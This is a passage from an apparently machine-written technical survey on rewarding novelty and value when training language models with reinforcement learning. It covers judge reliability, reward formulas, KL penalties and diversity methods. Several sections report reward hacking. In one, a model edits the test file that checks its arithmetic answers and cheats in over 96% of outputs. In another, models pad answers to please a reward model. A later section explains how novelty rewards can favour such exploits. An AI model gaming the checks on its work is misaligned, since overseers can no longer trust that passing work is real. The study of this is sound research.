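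Li and colleagues then used their judge to train a story-writing model with 72 billion parameters. The judge could only compare stories, so they picked one story at random from each group as a reference. Every other story earned +1 if the judge preferred it to the reference and −1 if not. This method needs only one comparison for each of the other stories, but the reward is coarse. If the reference is the best of eight stories, the other seven all earn −1, and the policy learns nothing about which of them was better.

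On 300 new prompts, people still preferred the trained model's stories to those of the model it was trained from 72.4% of the time, and to those of Gemini 2.5 Pro 59.1% of the time. The trained model also won 62.7% of comparisons with a version trained in the same way on the Bradley–Terry reward. A judge that disagrees with experts on almost a third of pairs can therefore still improve a policy, at least when the aim is better stories overall.

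### Separate signals for creativity

General preference data rewards whatever people like, which may be competent and familiar. Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, tried to make training pay more attention to creative answers. They started from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. For each pair, their loss is

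$$L = -(\lambda_d\,\delta + \lambda_n\,\nu + \lambda_s\,\xi + \lambda_q\,\gamma)\,\log \sigma(\beta\Delta)$$

Here $\Delta$ is how much more the policy favours the preferred response over the rejected one than a fixed reference model does, and $\beta$ is a constant. The terms in brackets score the preferred response, with adjustable weights $\lambda$:

- **Diversity** ($\delta$) is its average embedding distance from other preferred responses to the same prompt. Since this compares one response with a set of human answers, it is really a measure of novelty.
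- **Novelty** ($\nu$) is how much the spread of meanings among its words differs from the spread in the other responses. A response with an unusually narrow vocabulary therefore counts as novel too.
- **Surprise** ($\xi$) is its perplexity under the language model Gemma 2.
- **Quality** ($\gamma$) is its score from an existing reward model.

Suppose people preferred "sleep is a letter of resignation" in one pair and "sleep is a soft blanket" in another. The four scores are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 for the first response and 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 for the second. If every weight is 1, the scores add up to 2.6 and 1.4, so the policy learns almost twice as strongly from the first pair. But human raters still decide which response is preferred, so a bizarre answer that they rejected gains nothing from a high surprise score.

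The ratings come from MuCE, a collection of more than 200,000 human responses to over 30 kinds of creativity test, each rated by at least two people. Ismayilzada and colleagues used an algorithm to drop raters whose scores carried little information, then trained only on English responses whose raters all agreed, which left 42,058 pairs. This filtering removes noise, but it also removes answers that some people find brilliant and others find silly. The researchers acknowledge that it may hide real disagreement.

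Two trained models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, scored higher than GPT-4o and other general models on novelty, diversity and surprise, with little loss of quality. However, these tests used the same formulas as the training, so they mainly show that the optimisation worked. In a separate test, 15 people made 320 comparisons of sentence completions without knowing that the texts came from AI. The version trained with signals for novelty, diversity and surprise beat every baseline, including GPT-4o. Adding the quality signal made the results slightly worse.

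That human test covered only one task and four prompts, and it used each model's four highest-scoring responses out of 16, so it is weaker evidence about typical responses. Ismayilzada and colleagues, whose data includes tests of malevolent creativity, also found that the trained models were more likely to give toxic answers, even to harmless prompts.

### Checklists and separate axes

A designer with very few human ratings can write a checklist of what creativity involves and have a language model apply it. *Training Emergent Joint Associations* (Singh, Singha and colleagues, 2025) does this for associative thinking, the ability to connect ideas that seem unrelated. Its grader scores the associations in a text on how unusual they are, how many there are, how many different subjects they cover, and how fully the text develops them. The researchers refined the checklist using human ratings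 of 50 samples.

The grader's scores correlated with human creativity ratings of stories at 0.78. After training, three models improved by 10–13% at storytelling, according to the evaluator released with *LitBench*. Two of them also passed 6–8% more programming tests, while the third passed slightly fewer. The programming results are useful because no language model judged them. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the story results risk being circular, since one language model rewards the writing and another assesses it. The checklist also has no item for story quality, and a longer story has room for more associations.

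Scoring aspects of creativity separately can also show where judges are reliable. *CREward* (Han, Mahdavi-Amiri and colleagues, 2025) divides the creativity of pictured objects into geometry, material and texture. For example, a chair with a twisted seat has unusual geometry, and a chair made of jelly has an unusual material. Five people with design training compared images of chairs, cars, handbags, bowls and vases. The researchers then trained a reward model, also called CREward, on 5,000 pairs labelled entirely by the language model Gemma 3.

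Han and colleagues compared each model with the average of all five people's rankings, which is less noisy than any one person's ranking. The models' agreement with this average was sometimes higher than people's agreement with each other, but the two can't be compared directly. If two people's rankings correlate at $r$, a sixth person's ranking would correlate with the average of five at about $r\sqrt{5/(1+4r)}$. The third column gives this correlation, which is a fairer standard for the models.

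| Type of creativity | Two people | A sixth person and the average (estimate) | Gemini 2.5 Flash and the average | CREward and the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Material | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Texture | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Overall | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

By this standard, Gemini was about as good as another person on geometry and material, and better on texture. CREward was clearly worse than a person on geometry, which is a serious weakness because geometry correlated most strongly with people's overall judgments (0.84, compared with 0.58 for texture). A single overall score would therefore mostly reward strange shapes, while separate scores let a designer ask for an unusual material on a chair with an ordinary shape.

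### Research questions that only sound new

Model judges did much worse in a test of scientific novelty. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) introduces RQ-Bench, a benchmark built from 746 recent computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro reconstructed the research questions behind each paper. Other models then read the earlier papers that had influenced it, and each proposed five questions of its own.

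In each of 50 cases, two experts compared the authors' question with the best of GPT-5.5's five questions, without knowing which was which. The experts and two model judges used the same criteria to decide which question was less obvious.

| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
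| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts agreed with each other in 60% of cases but with the model judges in only 22–40%. Gemini had written the reconstructed versions of the authors' questions, so a preference for its own wording does not alone explain its judgements.

Gemini's preference for GPT-5.5's questions may be weaker than it looks. In the benchmark's main comparison, GPT-5.5 wins if any of its five questions scores higher than the authors' one, so ranking six equally good questions at random would give it the win 83% of the time. If Sinhahajari and colleagues counted these 50 cases the same way, Gemini's 82% is about what chance would produce. Even then, Gemini's rankings would not reflect the advantage that both experts saw in the authors' questions.

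The experts complained that many generated questions were narrow and stayed too close to one earlier paper. When asked directly about this, the model judges rated the authors' questions as less tied to a single source in 82% and 90% of cases, but their novelty judgments didn't reflect the difference. When the researchers changed the prompt so that Gemini wrote broader questions, Gemini's originality score for its own questions fell from 2.39 to 1.90 out of 3. Training on that score would push a policy back toward narrow questions.

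Rewarding embedding distance from the earlier papers would not have solved the problem. It would also have favoured the generated questions, because the authors' questions were closer in meaning to those papers.

### High marks for nonsense

The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* describes how Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested whether literary-sounding words alone could raise a model's rating. He began with three plain sentences about a man walking down a street in the rain and seeing a surveillance camera. He then made increasingly far-fetched versions by adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon. He had OpenAI's models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, rate each version out of 10 for literary quality, and repeated the tests many times.

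The models consistently rated the nonsense above the plain text, even with their reasoning features switched on. One highly rated version included "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". The plain text was a simple sentence about rain, which is a low standard to beat, and the report gives no average scores, so the size of the effect is unclear. Henry Shevlin, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, doubted that people are very different in this respect, but Heilig didn't compare the models with human readers in the reported experiment.

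### Why the same judge can be right and wrong

Other evidence favours model judges. In the study by Saakyan and colleagues, where professional writers judged most n-gram-novel text uncreative, a model judge's novelty ratings matched expert preferences better than an n-gram measure did. This doesn't contradict RQ-Bench or Heilig. An n-gram measure takes no account of whether a sentence makes sense, so a judge can outperform it and still make serious mistakes.

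Judges also do better when the differences are large. In *SAGE*, Wang and Zhou (2026) found that a model-based evaluation ranked canonical literature above pulp fiction, and pulp fiction above stories by language models. But the answers in a GRPO group are usually much more alike. Suppose a judge's scores correlate with human ratings at 0.78 across varied stories, as in the associative-thinking study. If the stories in a GRPO group vary a third as much in quality and the judge is just as noisy, the correlation falls to about 0.38.

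The kind of text being judged matters too. Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, damaged texts in different ways and measured how far a model's quality ratings fell. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered the ratings by only 0.41 points, compared with 2.8 for damaging the structure and 2.3 for damaging the voice. The difference in texts may explain why this seems to conflict with Heilig's result. A good story with simpler words still has its structure and voice, while three flat sentences about a street have little of either, so added vocabulary may have more influence on their rating.

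In most human writing, a rich vocabulary or a clearly stated research gap is a fair sign that the author put in some thought. A language model can easily produce either without that thought. This would explain why judges can work well on human texts and poorly on machine-written ones, as the LitBench reward model did. Training makes the difference larger, because a policy that learns to exploit a judge produces more of the outputs the judge overrates.

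### How much agreement to ask for

How often a language model judge should agree with people depends on how often people agree with each other. Suppose people compare pairs of outputs, and each person has an independent 80% chance of picking the one most people prefer. Two people will then agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs, and even a judge that always picked the majority's choice would agree with one person only 80% of the time. A designer should therefore have at least two people rate the same pairs, and require the judge to agree with each of them about as often as they agree with each other.

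A sensible minimum for a judge's rate of agreement with people, $q$, is about 65%, since Alibaba's judge produced clear improvements at 68%. The training signal weakens quickly below that. If a judge's errors are random, its average signal is proportional to $2q - 1$. That is 0.36 for a judge at 68% and 0.13 for one at 56.4%, so the weaker judge needs about eight times as many comparisons to give an equally clear signal. If two people agree on only 55% of pairs, no judge can meet this minimum, and the designer should use ratings only to reject clearly bad outputs.

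The pairs should come from the policy, with both answers responding to the same prompt, because those are the comparisons GRPO will make. The margin of error is about five percentage points with 300 pairs, but about 13 with 50, which is too wide to distinguish a useful judge from a poor one. The designer should repeat the test during training, since the policy's outputs change. The designer should also hide from the judge who wrote each text. *Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors* (Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora, 2026) found that models rated identical stories higher when they were labelled as human-written.

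Overall agreement can still hide a systematic bias. One judge might make random errors on 30% of pairs, while another might err on 30% because it prefers the more ornate text. Both score 70%, but random errors largely cancel out over many comparisons, while the second judge steadily trains the policy to write ornate prose. To find such a bias, the designer can pair good plain answers with nonsense, padded versions and paraphrases of familiar ideas, and check the judge's accuracy on each kind separately. The judge should reject almost all of the nonsense, because a policy can learn to produce any nonsense the judge accepts.

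These test texts need to be replaced regularly. After Heilig published an earlier version of his experiment, he noticed that GPT had begun to call some of his phrases a "literary experiment", which suggested to him that someone at OpenAI had trained the model to recognise them.

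## Combining novelty with value in one reward

GRPO needs a single number for each output, so a designer who scores novelty and value separately has to combine the two scores. The choice of formula matters most for ordinary answers that are right and strange answers that are wrong. Most experiments use maths problems, where value is whether the final answer is correct, but the same formulas work when value is a judge's rating of, for example, a metaphor.

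### Four answers, six formulas

Suppose the policy gives four answers to one problem. In the table, $v$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $n$ is novelty, and the novelty bonus has a weight of 1.5. The numbers are advantages, so training makes an answer more likely if its number is positive.

| Formula | Correct, common ($n$ = 0.1) | Correct, unusual ($n$ = 0.6) | Wrong, odd ($n$ = 0.9) | Wrong, common ($n$ = 0.1) |
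|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum: $v + 1.5n$ | 0.02 | 1.20 | 0.34 | −1.56 |
| Product: $v \times n$ | −0.30 | 1.71 | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| Gate: $v + 1.5n$ if correct, otherwise 0 | 0.48 | 1.41 | −0.94 | −0.94 |
| Capped gate: the same, with a bonus of at most 0.3 | 0.87 | 1.12 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Late bonus: advantage for correctness, plus $1.5n$ if correct | 1.15 | 1.90 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Scaled advantage: advantage for correctness, times $n$ if positive | 0.10 | 0.60 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

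With the summed reward, the odd wrong answer earns 1.35 and the common correct one earns 1.15. Training would therefore make the wrong answer more likely. Any novelty weight below 1.25 ranks the correct answer higher in this group, but the safe limit depends on the spread of the novelty scores, which changes as the policy learns.

The product gives no reward for a wrong answer, but it also makes the common correct answer less likely just because it is common. That may suit a request for an original metaphor, where a common answer like "blanket" is a failure, but it would be a poor way to teach arithmetic. The gate makes both correct answers more likely and both wrong ones less likely.

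### A gate can still favour unreliable methods

A gate scores one answer at a time, but training reinforces whole methods of answering. Suppose a policy can use a common method that is right 90% of the time and has a novelty score of 0.1, or an unusual method that is right less often and has a novelty score of 0.6. Under the gate, the common method earns an average reward of 0.9 × 1.15 = 1.035. The unusual method earns 1.9 when it is right, so its average reward is higher if it is right more than 54% of the time. It would have to be right 80% of the time under the capped gate, but only 15% under the product. A designer can decide how much less reliable than the common method a new method may be, then use this calculation to choose a cap.

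*ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of setting the weight too high. The method measures how far an answer is from the most similar answer among the others in its group and the policy's recent correct answers to the same problem. It then gives correct answers a late bonus. When every answer in the group is wrong, the method also restarts from a partial solution that the model wrote with little uncertainty. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, and averaged its results over six maths benchmarks. Pass@16 is the share of problems for which at least one of 16 attempts succeeds.

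| Weight of the novelty bonus | Accuracy of a single attempt | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| 0.5 | 48.2% | 68.2% |
| 1 | 52.0% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 41.6% | 60.9% |

Ordinary GRPO scored 47.1% and 66.4%, so a weight of 5 was worse than no bonus, even though wrong answers never received the bonus. The reason may be that a larger weight favors less reliable methods. In a group where half the answers are correct, the unusual method in the example would need a 73% success rate to overtake the common one with a weight of 1, but only a 45% success rate with a weight of 5.

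At the best weight, the novelty bonus without the restarts produced most of the improvement over GRPO, raising the scores to 51.1% and 70.6%. The gains were smaller on a second model, Nemotron-1.5B, where the full method added 1.0 point to single-attempt accuracy and 2.6 points to pass@16. Measuring the embedding distances added about 200 seconds to each training step.

### Before or after normalisation

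Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, even a tiny novelty bonus acts at full strength on problems that the policy can already solve. Suppose all four answers in a group are correct, three with a novelty of 0.1 and one with 0.6. Under the gate, the three common answers each get an advantage of −0.58 and the unusual one gets 1.73, so training lowers the probability of three correct answers. Cutting the novelty weight from 1.5 to 0.001 does not change these advantages, because the normalisation cancels the weight whenever novelty is the only difference within a group.

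With the late bonus, the same four answers get 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.90. The weight keeps its meaning and no correct answer loses probability. Hu, Jia and colleagues justify their design similarly, arguing that a bonus added before normalisation changes the group's mean and spread, which distorts the reward for correctness. In the first table, for example, the gate cut the common correct answer's advantage from 1 to 0.48.

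A smaller flaw of a late bonus is that it can reinforce every answer even when nothing distinguishes them. If all four answers had a novelty of 0.6, for example, each would get an advantage of 0.9. Subtracting the average bonus of the correct answers would prevent this, but it would also slightly penalise the more common correct answers.

Another option is to stop dividing by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training image generators, found that this reduced reward hacking but did not solve the problem by itself.

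### What happens without the gate

In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared a gated bonus, which only correct answers receive, with ungated ones. Their method, DIVER, uses the gated bonus to reward answers that differ from the others in their group in either wording or formulas. The bonus is capped, and its weight falls during training.

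When the researchers gave the bonus to all answers, or only to wrong ones, responses became extremely long and accuracy fell sharply. A model can easily make an answer different by making it long and rambling. A length penalty stopped responses from growing, but accuracy remained poor. With the gate, a model with 7 billion parameters averaged 43.1% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 40.7% for a strong version of GRPO. On three benchmarks outside maths, it averaged 58.8%, compared with 55.2%.

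The paper also includes a proof that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. The proof relies on potential-based shaping, which rewards the agent for each change in some quantity, so that the intermediate terms cancel out. The best policy stays the same only if the remaining term doesn't depend on the answer, but in DIVER that term is the diversity of the finished answer. A policy that maximises the reward will therefore prefer the more unusual of two correct answers. This is the purpose of the bonus, but it means that the protection comes from the gate and the cap, not from the theorem.

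### Setting the threshold when value is a rating

A correct answer passes the gate by definition, but a metaphor with a rating of 6 out of 10 passes only if the designer sets the threshold at 6 or below. A single threshold for all prompts would be too easy for some and impossible for others. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) solves this by having a frozen copy of the original model answer each prompt five times. A reward model rates the five answers, and the threshold is

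$$\tau = s_{\min} + \alpha\,(s_{\max} - \bar{s})$$

where $s_{\min}$, $\bar{s}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest, average and highest ratings. Suppose the ratings are 2, 4, 5, 5 and 9, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The threshold is then 2 + 0.5 × (9 − 5) = 4, so an answer that is slightly worse than the old average can still earn the novelty bonus. A separate reward for quality encourages the policy to do better than the threshold, but levels off so that it can't dominate.

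During training, the model answers each prompt in six numbered roles ("You are role 1", and so on). Each answer above the threshold earns a bonus based on how much it differs from the most similar of the other five answers. After this training, an 8-billion-parameter model named 40 different shades of blue in 100 attempts, up from 18. Its average on seven general benchmarks rose from 62.9% to 73.2%.

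The paper compared the gate with a sum at three weights. At a weight of 1, the sum increased diversity much less than the gate did. At 10 and 100, it increased diversity considerably, but the model answered the general benchmarks less accurately when using its roles. A reward for diversity alone produced the most varied answers, but accuracy in those roles collapsed. These results are good evidence that a gate is easier to tune than a sum.

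The gate did not remove every problem. Quality fell on both scientific tasks, from 4.03 to 3.80 for hypotheses and from 4.25 to 3.96 for proposed papers. One model trained with the method learned to begin its answers with empty phrases such as "As a model", because the reward model scored longer responses higher. When the researchers asked for a well-received book, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times, while the trained model named six different books. The variety was rather narrow, though, because four of the books, *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*, had similar titles.

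### Scaling the advantage

GARDO uses the scaled advantage from the first table. It generates 24 images for a prompt and multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour. Negative advantages are left unchanged, so novelty can't make up for a bad image, and there is no weight to tune. But distances are usually below 1, so the multiplication weakens the reward for good images relative to the penalty for bad ones.

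The method also applies the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of images whose reward is suspiciously high compared with the ratings of two other reward models. It periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy so that the penalty doesn't hold back a policy that has improved. He and colleagues tested the method on GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the right objects in the right places. They did not use HPSv3, a model of human preferences, in training.

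| Training | GenEval score | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the diversity term | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

The diversity term made the images more varied and improved their HPSv3 score without lowering the score that training optimized. But GARDO's images still scored lower on HPSv3 than the untrained model's, so some of the damage from training remained.

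### A frozen reference or a moving one

ExTra, DIVER, GARDO and *Forty Shades of Blue* all compare an answer with the policy's current or recent outputs. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* instead uses a fixed reference, rewarding correct solutions that are unlikely under a frozen copy of the model. The paper's reason is that a moving reference drifts toward whatever the policy already does well, so an unusual method loses its bonus once the policy uses it often.

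The bonus takes three steps:

1. The frozen copy computes the surprisal of every token in a solution, and the program averages the 100 highest values.
2. Among the correct solutions to the same problem, the program converts these averages to z-scores and limits them to between −2 and 2.
3. It multiplies the z-score by 0.1 and adds the result to the reward.

Averaging over a whole text can hide a new idea, and the first step addresses this problem. The solutions ran to about 25,000 tokens, most of them predictable, so the averages over all tokens were almost identical. Using only the 100 most surprising tokens made the differences between solutions 10 to 15 times as large.

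A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on logic puzzles, solved 29 of 100 difficult maths problems without the bonus and 36 with it, given 32 attempts at each problem. Training without the bonus reduced the model's use of tentative hypotheses by 70% and of backtracking by 80%. The bonus restored backtracking completely and hypotheses to about 60% of their earlier level.

That explanation of the gain is plausible, but the gain itself is uncertain. Both versions solved 20 of the problems, only the version with the bonus solved another 16, and only the version without it solved another 9. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16–9 would occur about 23% of the time. The bonus also barely changed the accuracy of a single attempt (3.2%, compared with 2.8%), and it lowered the score on one of the training puzzles from 79.5% to 46%.

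No full-scale test compared a frozen reference with a moving one, so the preference rests mainly on the argument about drift, which is strongest when the aim is novelty. A frozen reference doesn't stop a policy from settling on one unusual method, because the method stays unusual relative to the frozen copy. A moving reference discourages this, so it is the better choice when the aim is variety.

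### When the KL penalty uses the same model

When the novelty reward and the KL penalty use the same frozen model, they partly cancel, and the result depends on the ratio of their weights.

Let $p$ be the frozen model, $\lambda$ the weight of the novelty reward and $\beta$ the weight of the KL penalty. The novelty reward for an output $x$ is $R(x) = -\lambda \ln p(x)$, and training maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[R(x)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p)$$

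He and colleagues use the standard solution to this kind of problem, which is that the best policy multiplies each of the frozen model's probabilities by $e^{R(x)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Substituting the novelty reward gives

$$\pi^*(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{-(\lambda/\beta)\ln p(x)} = p(x)^{\,1-\lambda/\beta}$$

If $\lambda/\beta$ is below 1, the exponent is positive. The most likely outputs stay the most likely, but the distribution becomes flatter. Raising the sampling temperature has the same effect, because a temperature of $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$. A ratio of 0.5 corresponds to a temperature of 2. The match is exact for one-token answers but only approximate for longer ones, because a sampler applies the temperature to each token separately. The designer could therefore get roughly the same result by changing that setting instead of training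 the model.

At a ratio of 1, the exponent is zero and every output becomes equally likely. A text policy would then produce almost only nonsense, because senseless strings vastly outnumber sensible ones. Above 1, the exponent is negative and the policy favors the outputs to which the frozen model assigns the lowest probability.

Suppose a frozen model can produce three outputs when asked for a metaphor for sleep: a blanket (probability 0.9), a letter of resignation (0.09) and a string of nonsense (0.01). The table gives their probabilities under the best policy, in that order. In the last two columns, both metaphors have a value of 1, the nonsense has a value of 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5.

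| $\lambda/\beta$ | Novelty only | Novelty plus value | Value, with novelty behind a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70%, 22%, 7% | 75%, 24%, 1% | 76%, 24%, 0.1% |
| 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 47%, 47%, 6% | 50%, 50%, 0.1% |
| 2 | 1%, 10%, 89% | 4%, 43%, 53% | 9%, 91%, under 0.1% |

Adding value multiplies each output's share by $e^{v/\beta}$ before rescaling, so the best policy becomes

$$\pi^*(x) \propto p(x)^{\,1-\lambda/\beta}\,e^{v(x)/\beta}$$

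At a ratio of 2 this is not enough, and nonsense is still the most common output. With a gate, the nonsense earns no novelty reward and keeps only its small original share. The letter of resignation then gets 91%, as the designer wanted. So a ratio above 1 is useful only with a gate, and it is necessary if the unusual metaphor is to overtake the usual one of equal value.

The ratio can easily exceed 1 by accident. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's KL weight was 0.001, so a novelty weight $\lambda$ of 0.1 would give a ratio of 100. If the reward uses the average surprisal per token, the designer has to divide $\lambda$ by the number of tokens before computing the ratio, which is then 1 for a 100-token poem. The main experiments in ExTra and DIVER used no KL penalty. Without one, only the gate, the cap and the end of the training run limit the effect of the novelty reward.

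### Paying for closeness to people

Some researchers have found it useful to reward the opposite of novelty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, train a policy together with a discriminator, a second model that learns to tell the policy's outputs from a set of demonstrations, usually written by people. The reward is a product:

$$r = v \times D(x)$$

Here $v$ is 1 if the output passes an automatic test, and $D(x)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the output is a demonstration. If people produce a certain kind of output with probability $h$ and the policy produces it with probability $\pi$, a perfect discriminator would give

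$$D = \frac{h}{h + \pi}$$

In one experiment, about 10% of human stories had an ominous tone, compared with more than half of the policy's stories after ordinary reinforcement learning. With $h = 0.1$ and $\pi = 0.5$, $D$ is 0.17, so another ominous story would receive little reward. If the policy wrote ominous stories only 2% of the time, $D$ would be 0.83. The reward therefore discourages the policy from overusing any one feature. It is also zero for an output that no person would produce.

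The method worked on three quite different tasks. In bug fixing, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% while the edits stayed as small as those of human programmers, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning tended to rewrite the whole program. In story writing, a judge preferred 22% of the stories to a human one, up from 2%. Ordinary training did slightly better on that measure, but its stories were less varied. The discriminator read summaries because it relied heavily on length when given the full stories.

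The third task tested reward hacking. The model had to solve an arithmetic puzzle and return two files, its solution and a test to check it. It could cheat by editing the test. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model cheated in more than 96% of its outputs, with a KL weight of 0, 0.001 or 0.01. With the discriminator, it cheated in 1%, and the share of puzzles actually solved rose from 20% to 60%. Cheating increased briefly around the 30th step and then almost vanished, perhaps because the discriminator had learned to recognise it.

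Damani and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty failed because it works token by token, and a cheating output can share most of its tokens with an honest one. The demonstrations in this task came from another language model, o4-mini, and 10% of them cheated. The result therefore shows the benefit of staying close to mostly honest examples, but is only indirect evidence for the benefit of staying close to human ones.

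Multiplying the two terms was essential here. If they were added, an output that cheats would still earn 1 + 0 = 1 when the discriminator recognises it, while an honest failed attempt might earn 0 + 0.5 = 0.5. With a product, the same cheating output earns 1 × 0 = 0. Multiplying suits this reward because the designer wants both properties in every output, but it suits novelty less well because an ordinary correct answer is usually still worth something.

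A second team applied the same idea to music. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* trains a model to accompany a melody with chords in real time. Rewarding only musical coherence often makes such models' output less varied, so the researchers add a discriminator.

### The safeguard that a novelty reward removes

The central proposal for creativity is to reward outputs that are good and that people were unlikely to produce. In the arithmetic task, an edited test file fits that description because it passes the automatic check and is rare among the demonstrations. If 90% of the demonstrations are honest solutions and 10% are cheating, a surprisal reward gives 0.11 for honesty and 2.3 for cheating. Adding that reward, with a weight of 0.1, to a reward of 1 for passing the check gives totals of 1.01 and 1.23.

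A gate doesn't help, because the gate is the test that the model has edited. The two outputs would have tied without the novelty reward, and the output that left the test alone would have won with a reward for closeness. More generally, outputs that exploit a flawed check tend to be ones that people rarely write, so rewarding closeness lowers their score and rewarding distance raises it.

Novelty rewards are still usable, but the measure of value has to be more reliable than it would without them. GARDO applies its KL penalty only to images whose reward looks suspicious. Similarly, a designer could require a second, independent check only for the outputs with the largest novelty bonuses. In the arithmetic task, running the solution against a clean copy of the test would be enough.

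A reward might also favor closeness in some features of an output and distance in others. Damani and colleagues choose which features the discriminator receives. For a metaphor, the discriminator could evaluate only the grammar and whether the text answers the request, while the novelty score could depend only on the comparison being made. The sentence about a letter of resignation would score well on both, and a random string would fail the discriminator's test. For a program, the discriminator could check which files the policy changed, and the novelty score could compare the algorithms. None of these teams has tested such a combination, and it would work only if the two sets of features could be kept separate.

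## Keeping outputs varied as training proceeds

A reward that combines novelty with value can still teach a policy to give everyone the same answer. In the earlier example of a gated novelty reward, a ratio of 2 raised the letter-of-resignation metaphor's share of answers from 9% to 91%. A first-time reader may enjoy that metaphor, but someone who asks the model repeatedly will find it as predictable as the blanket metaphor was before training.

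### The creative paradox

Training makes successful outputs more likely to recur, and an output that keeps recurring is no longer new. Albalak and colleagues call this the creative paradox. Repetition does no harm in arithmetic, where a policy should always give the right answer, but in creative work it removes the novelty that earned the reward.

A frozen reference set does nothing to discourage such repetition, whereas a reward for distance from the policy's other current samples falls as an answer spreads. Suppose a blanket has a value of 0.9, a letter of resignation has a value of 0.6, and the reward is value times the share of other samples that differ. When a share $p$ of the samples are blankets, the average rewards are

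$$r_{\text{blanket}} = 0.9\,(1-p), \qquad r_{\text{letter}} = 0.6\,p$$

These are equal when $p$ is 0.6. Above that share, blankets get less reward than letters and training makes blankets rarer, so the policy tends towards a 60–40 mixture. This kind of reward stops the policy from settling on one answer, but it doesn't encourage a third, because a policy that kept giving the same two metaphors in those proportions would keep getting the same reward.

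### Grouping outputs by meaning

To use such a reward, a designer has to decide when two outputs count as different. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, trained a classifier on human judgments of whether two responses mean the same thing. Their method, DARLING, uses it to sort the responses to a prompt into groups. In a sample of $n$ responses, one that belongs to a group of size $m$ has a diversity score of

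$$D = \frac{n-m}{n-1}$$

The reward is this score multiplied by a quality score from a reward model. DARLING doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so each advantage is the reward minus the average reward. The table shows eight metaphors for sleep, all with a quality of 1.

| Metaphor | Responses | Diversity score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blankets and quilts | 5 | 0.43 | −0.18 |
| Boats | 2 | 0.86 | +0.25 |
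| Letter of resignation | 1 | 1.00 | +0.39 |

If the letter's quality were only 0.4, its advantage would be −0.13, so rarity doesn't make up for poor quality. The quality scores need to be positive, because multiplying a negative score by a larger diversity score would give a rare answer a lower score than a common one of the same quality.

Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 ordinary user requests. They counted distinct responses on NoveltyBench and had GPT-4o compare the models' creative writing with a standard set of answers.

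| Training | Distinct responses, 8B model | Writing win rate, 8B model | Distinct responses, 70B model | Writing win rate, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.28 | 7.1% | 2.95 | 17.7% |
| GRPO on quality alone | 2.08 | 61.1% | 2.31 | 89.7% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 68.8% | 4.26 | 91.2% |

DARLING mostly kept the smaller model from losing variety, since 5.49 is barely above where the model started. The larger model became clearly more varied than before training. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation was essential, because including it lowered the smaller model's count from 5.49 to 3.35. Adding quality and diversity instead of multiplying them made little difference (5.23). Replacing the classifier with a count of unshared four-word sequences lowered the figure to 3.59, and on maths problems the policy learned to exploit this measure with irrelevant text.

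One of the paper's examples shows how much depends on the classifier. A user asks for a single shop that sells leather wallets, with no reasoning. The untrained 70B model answers "Amazon" four times. After training, it suggests Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each with a long explanation the user asked not to see. Li and colleagues consider the two Bellroy answers meaningfully different because the reasons differ, but both recommend the same shop.

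DARLING also helped on competition maths. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with it solved 26.9% of problems in a single attempt, compared with 23.4% after ordinary GRPO. With 128 attempts per problem, it solved 61.0%, compared with 53.4%.

### Rare ways of solving a problem

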